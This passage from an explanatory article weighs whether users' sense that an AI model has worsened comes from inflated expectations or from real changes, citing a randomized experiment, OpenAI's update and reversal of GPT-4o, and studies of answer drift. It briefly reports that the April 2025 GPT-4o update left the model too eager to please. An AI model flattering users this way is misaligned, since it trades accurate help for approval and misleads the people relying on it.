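The apparent lack of a link with quality is uncertain, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores were noisy enough that they could hide a real relationship. They correlated only weakly with human judges' scores (about 0.30, roughly as well as the judges agreed with each other). People who said a model had fallen short then lowered their rating of it, which is also unsurprising. The effect of the description is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the description at random.

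Someone who says that a model has got worse may therefore be comparing it with what they expected, not with what the old model did. Altman introduced GPT-5 as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", which put its users in much the same position as the participants whose models were oversold. But Morabito and colleagues' participants each used one model for one session, so none of them saw a model replaced. The experiment is a reason to check reports of a change, but not to assume that they are false.

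Some users who suspect that a model has changed are right. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Within days, early use and feedback showed that the model had become too eager to please, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In January 2026, the company accidentally reduced how long one of its models spent thinking on the "Extended" setting, and restored the setting in February. A user who noticed worse answers during those weeks might have blamed their own prompts.

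People who suspect a change can test for it on a small scale by resending old prompts and comparing the new answers with the ones they kept. They would need to send each prompt several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt without any update. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed within the March version and 7.0% within the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed.
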